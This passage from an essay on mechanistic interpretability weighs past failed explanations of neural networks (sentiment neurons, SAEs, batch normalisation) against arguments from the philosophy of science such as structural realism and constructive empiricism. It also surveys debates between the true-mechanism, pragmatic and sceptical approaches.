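The number of known failures also depends on how hard people look for them. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who helped create *AxBench* and several intervention methods, wrote in 2026 that interpretability researchers worry about setbacks more than anyone else in AI. He contrasts them with researchers in post-training (the refinement of a model after its main training), who did not declare a crisis when reports appeared that some of their field's supposed breakthroughs came from contaminated data.

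Later accounts can exaggerate failures as well as successes. Joshi and colleagues write that removing part-of-speech information had "minimal effect" on BERT's ability to predict words. But Elazar and colleagues had reported severe damage, which later work reduced but did not eliminate.

### The parts that survived

Realists' second answer is that theories seldom fail completely. In 1989 John Worrall proposed *structural realism*, the view that the relations a theory describes can survive even if the things it describes do not exist. The usual example is Fresnel's equations for the reflection of light, which survived in Maxwell's theory although physicists later gave up the ether through which Fresnel thought light travelled. In *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*, Worrall presents structural realism as a way to respect both the miracle argument and the pessimistic one. Stathis Psillos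 has similarly argued that the parts of a theory that produced its successes tend to last.

Kyle Stanford considers these victories Pyrrhic because scientists at the time could not tell which part of a theory would survive, and it is easy to call that part essential afterward.

It is often possible to tell in advance which part of an explanation of a neural network will fail. The parts that survived were usually close to what somebody had measured, while later evidence overturned claims that went further. For example, the sentiment neuron does predict sentiment, but the claim that it holds nearly all the sentiment information was wrong. A reader in 2017 could have separated those two claims using only the experiments. The cases in this history were selected because some part of each was overturned, so they provide little evidence of how often explanations fail, but more evidence of which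 part is likely to fail first.

Batch normalisation is a less comforting case. The finding that it speeds up training has held up, but little is left of the original explanation for this beyond the possibility that unstable inputs can do harm.

Joshi and colleagues apply a form of structural realism to neural networks. They suggest asking which relations stay the same across every explanation that fits the evidence, instead of asking which explanation identifies the true parts. For example, a researcher would claim that GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle, but leave open which axes to use to describe it.

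The record of past failures can also overstate how wrong earlier theories were, because a failed theory may have been about something real. Laudan's examples include Wegener's theory of moving continents, which did badly for some thirty years and became standard geology only after major changes. To a lesser degree, the same happened to the idea that language models store sentiment compactly, which failed when applied to a single neuron but did better when applied to a single direction.

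### Whether interventions make the difference

Defenders of present explanations can say that the methods have improved. Le and colleagues named their face neuron without changing anything in the network, whereas Gurnee and colleagues changed "spider" to "ant" and found that the number of legs in the network's answer changed too. Interventions can produce evidence against an explanation that fits a list of top examples, so using them should lower the chance that a wrong explanation is accepted.

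The change is less decisive than it sounds. Laudan counted effective interventions in nature as part of a theory's success, so the pessimistic argument also applies to false theories that let people control things. Similarly, ROME reliably changed facts in layers where causal tracing had found little effect, and patching can change a model's output through a unit that is zero in every normal run.

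Potts, whose group develops methods for finding directions by intervention, treats this last case as a philosophical puzzle. The route through the idle unit exists in the network's arithmetic, but no input can activate it. Potts asks whether you would care that you could sing opera arias if you could do so only under impossible cosmic circumstances. Such a route is irrelevant to someone who wants to know how a model produces its ordinary answers, but it could matter to someone who plans to edit the model's activations.

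Potts's group has compared its methods with random baselines since its earliest work, and reports that structure found in random networks does not carry over meaningfully to new cases. Testing explanations on new cases is therefore a good defence, but a researcher who uses every relevant example to find a direction has none left for the test. Potts also cites a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that very powerful nonlinear methods can find arbitrary structure in a network, and concedes that demanding harder tests will not solve this problem.

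Many papers still use stronger language than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They call this a pilot study and describe the gaps between claims and evidence as potential, because verbs such as "encodes" may just be a convention of the field. Even so, the result is consistent with Lin and Liu's small audit of causal assumptions.

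### Two communities and a fashion

Part of the trouble is how researchers learn about each other's work. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe two communities that studied the same language models. The older grew out of language processing and had its own workshop and conference track by 2020. The younger began in computer vision, where Chris Olah coined the term *mechanistic interpretability* in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps. It moved to language models in 2021 and attracted people worried about the dangers of AI. Until mid-2023 it published mostly on blogs and forums, and the reading lists in popular guides for newcomers began with work from 2021 or 2022.

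The word "mechanistic" now has four meanings: research on causal mechanisms, any study of a model's insides, the work of the younger community, and interpretability in general. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the last meaning partly to incentives, since the younger community had keen students and millions in grants. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) want philosophers to be regular partners in clarifying the field's concepts.

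The split harmed the science because the younger community repeated old debates about correlation and causation. By 2019, critics had pointed out that some probes seemed to extract more information from random word vectors than from trained ones. In 2025, Heap and colleagues published a similar warning about scores for SAE latents. However, Saphra and Wiegreffe do not show that ignorance of earlier work caused any particular failure, and the older community had made many of these mistakes first. Saphra and Wiegreffe also saw signs by 2024 that the two communities were coming together.

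SAEs are the clearest recent example of a fashion in interpretability. According to Potts, people treated interpretability and SAEs as the same thing from late May 2024 to late March 2025. This began with Anthropic's demonstration of a version of Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic had not compared the demonstration with simply asking for the bridge in a prompt. Potts met junior researchers who thought SAEs were the only conceivable approach, and compares this to saying "carpentry" to mean hammers.

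According to Potts, most criticism had little influence until influential insiders joined in, and opinion then swung too far the other way. Potts was a participant whose benchmark was among the criticisms, and offers no count of papers or opinions to support the dates. Outside criticism did have some influence on the insiders, since the Google DeepMind team that lowered the priority of SAE research in March 2025 gave other teams' negative results as part of its reason.

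Some of these pressures still exist. Textbooks still give the original explanation of batch normalisation, and new work from Anthropic still draws quick attention, as the workspace claim did in 2026. In that case, the attention led researchers to review the claim and try to replicate it within months, which is better than spending a year imitating the work.

Olah and Adam Jermyn, both of Anthropic, have defended a style of work that might seem to encourage such fashions. In Potts's summary, they argue that the field is still working out its goals, so researchers should be free to explore without benchmarks, fixed measures or set ideas of what counts as a result. Potts partly agrees but warns that without shared tests, outsiders struggle to get attention while well-known groups get it whatever they do. Potts began in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program is still called a "program"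 after more than 30 years.

The two positions conflict less if exploration and testing are separate stages. The work on curve detectors began with careful observation and moved on to predictions that could fail. A usefulness benchmark such as *AxBench* would not have tested whether those neurons detect curves.

### True mechanisms, useful tools or neither

People who accept the same record of failures still disagree about what to do next. The most ambitious answer is to keep looking for the true mechanism. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that a trained network contains a single correct explanation of its behaviour, called the *ur-explanation*, which consists of the network's computations described in terms of its learned representations. On this view, a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its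 steps match the network's activations at each layer, so matching the outputs alone is not enough.

They support this view by applying the realists' miracle argument twice. First, networks do so well on new inputs that it would be a miracle if their representations corresponded to nothing in the world. Second, if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer and the results of interventions, it would be a miracle if it were badly wrong. They think the explanation of modular addition meets this standard and admit that some others do not.

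The second step is hard to reconcile with the XOR network, in which two different algorithms both matched the activations perfectly under intervention. No miracle was involved, only too few inputs to tell the algorithms apart. Ayonrinde and Jaburi know the problem. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), opens with the two accounts of group multiplication, which they call mutually inconsistent, and proposes criteria for choosing between rivals. One is that a good explanation should be *hard to vary*, meaning that no small edit improves this score:

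score = log(accuracy) − complexity

Suppose an explanation has a log accuracy of −30 and a complexity of 50, for a score of −30 − 50 = −80. Adding an exception that increases the complexity by 10 and raises the log accuracy to −26 lowers the score to −86, so the exception is not worth adding. If the exception instead raised the log accuracy to −5, the score would rise to −65, which would mean the original explanation was missing something important.

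Preferring simpler explanations would penalise a label such as "song titles, or dates, or taking things out of pockets", which gets longer with each new collection of text. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that interpretability has no settled measure of simplicity. Their criteria also rely on the assumption that simpler explanations are more likely to be true, and training a network does not necessarily favour mechanisms that people find simple.

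Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, also favour the search for mechanisms. They recommend the coordinated strategies that biologists use to work out how an organism's parts function together, because safety requires understanding the whole system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that circuit studies currently mostly explain one task at a time.

Another answer is to judge explanations by their usefulness. In December 2025 a group led by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed what it called a pragmatic vision for interpretability. According to Potts, the group thought the original plan to reverse-engineer large models completely had done too little for its near-term goals. As Joshi and colleagues describe the new criterion, researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, and judge methods by the results.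 The researchers who repeated the dead-salmon exercise on BERT also call their proposal pragmatic, but they would treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and state its uncertainty and the rival explanations.

Past failures threaten Nanda's version less, because a probe that catches harmful requests is useful even if no one can say how the model represents harm. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a chosen task means little unless it carries over to other situations, and that showing it does again requires evidence that rules out rival explanations. They give the example of SAE probes that failed on unfamiliar data.

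That example supports the pragmatists as much as their critics, because ordinary tests on new data were enough to reveal the failure. The critics' objection is stronger when nobody can run the test in advance. For example, a company may want to know how a model would behave in a situation that has never arisen, and it could not learn this even from good results on every available task.

*Constructive empiricism*, a philosophical view from 1980, falls between these two positions. On this view, scientists can accept a theory because it predicts what they observe, without believing its claims about things they cannot observe. Joshi and colleagues illustrate it with SAEs, which researchers could use for prediction and control without claiming that the latents are the model's own concepts. Marks's defence of SAEs as "fancy clustering" is close to this view.

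The most pessimistic answer is that the search for mechanisms was a mistake. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) write that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour, and blame a flawed foundational assumption. If they are right, more effort of the same kind won't help.

The sceptics' verdict is too sweeping. The account of the name-choosing circuit helped researchers deliberately make GPT-2 Small fail, and the account of modular addition explains a trained network in detail. But GPT-2 Small is an old, small model and the modular addition network is tiny, so the sceptics' doubts about large models are harder to dismiss.

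Ayonrinde and Jaburi support the search for mechanisms, but they say it would fail, however careful the experiments, if networks relied mostly on *alien concepts* for their important computations. People could not understand such concepts even with good explanations and plenty of time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that networks do not rely on them this heavily, but they offer no argument and invite others to prove or refute the conjecture. Potts objects to giving up on full reverse-engineering after about four years, when the goal might reasonably take 40 or even 400. That is a good reason to continue the research, but not to trust any particular explanation now.
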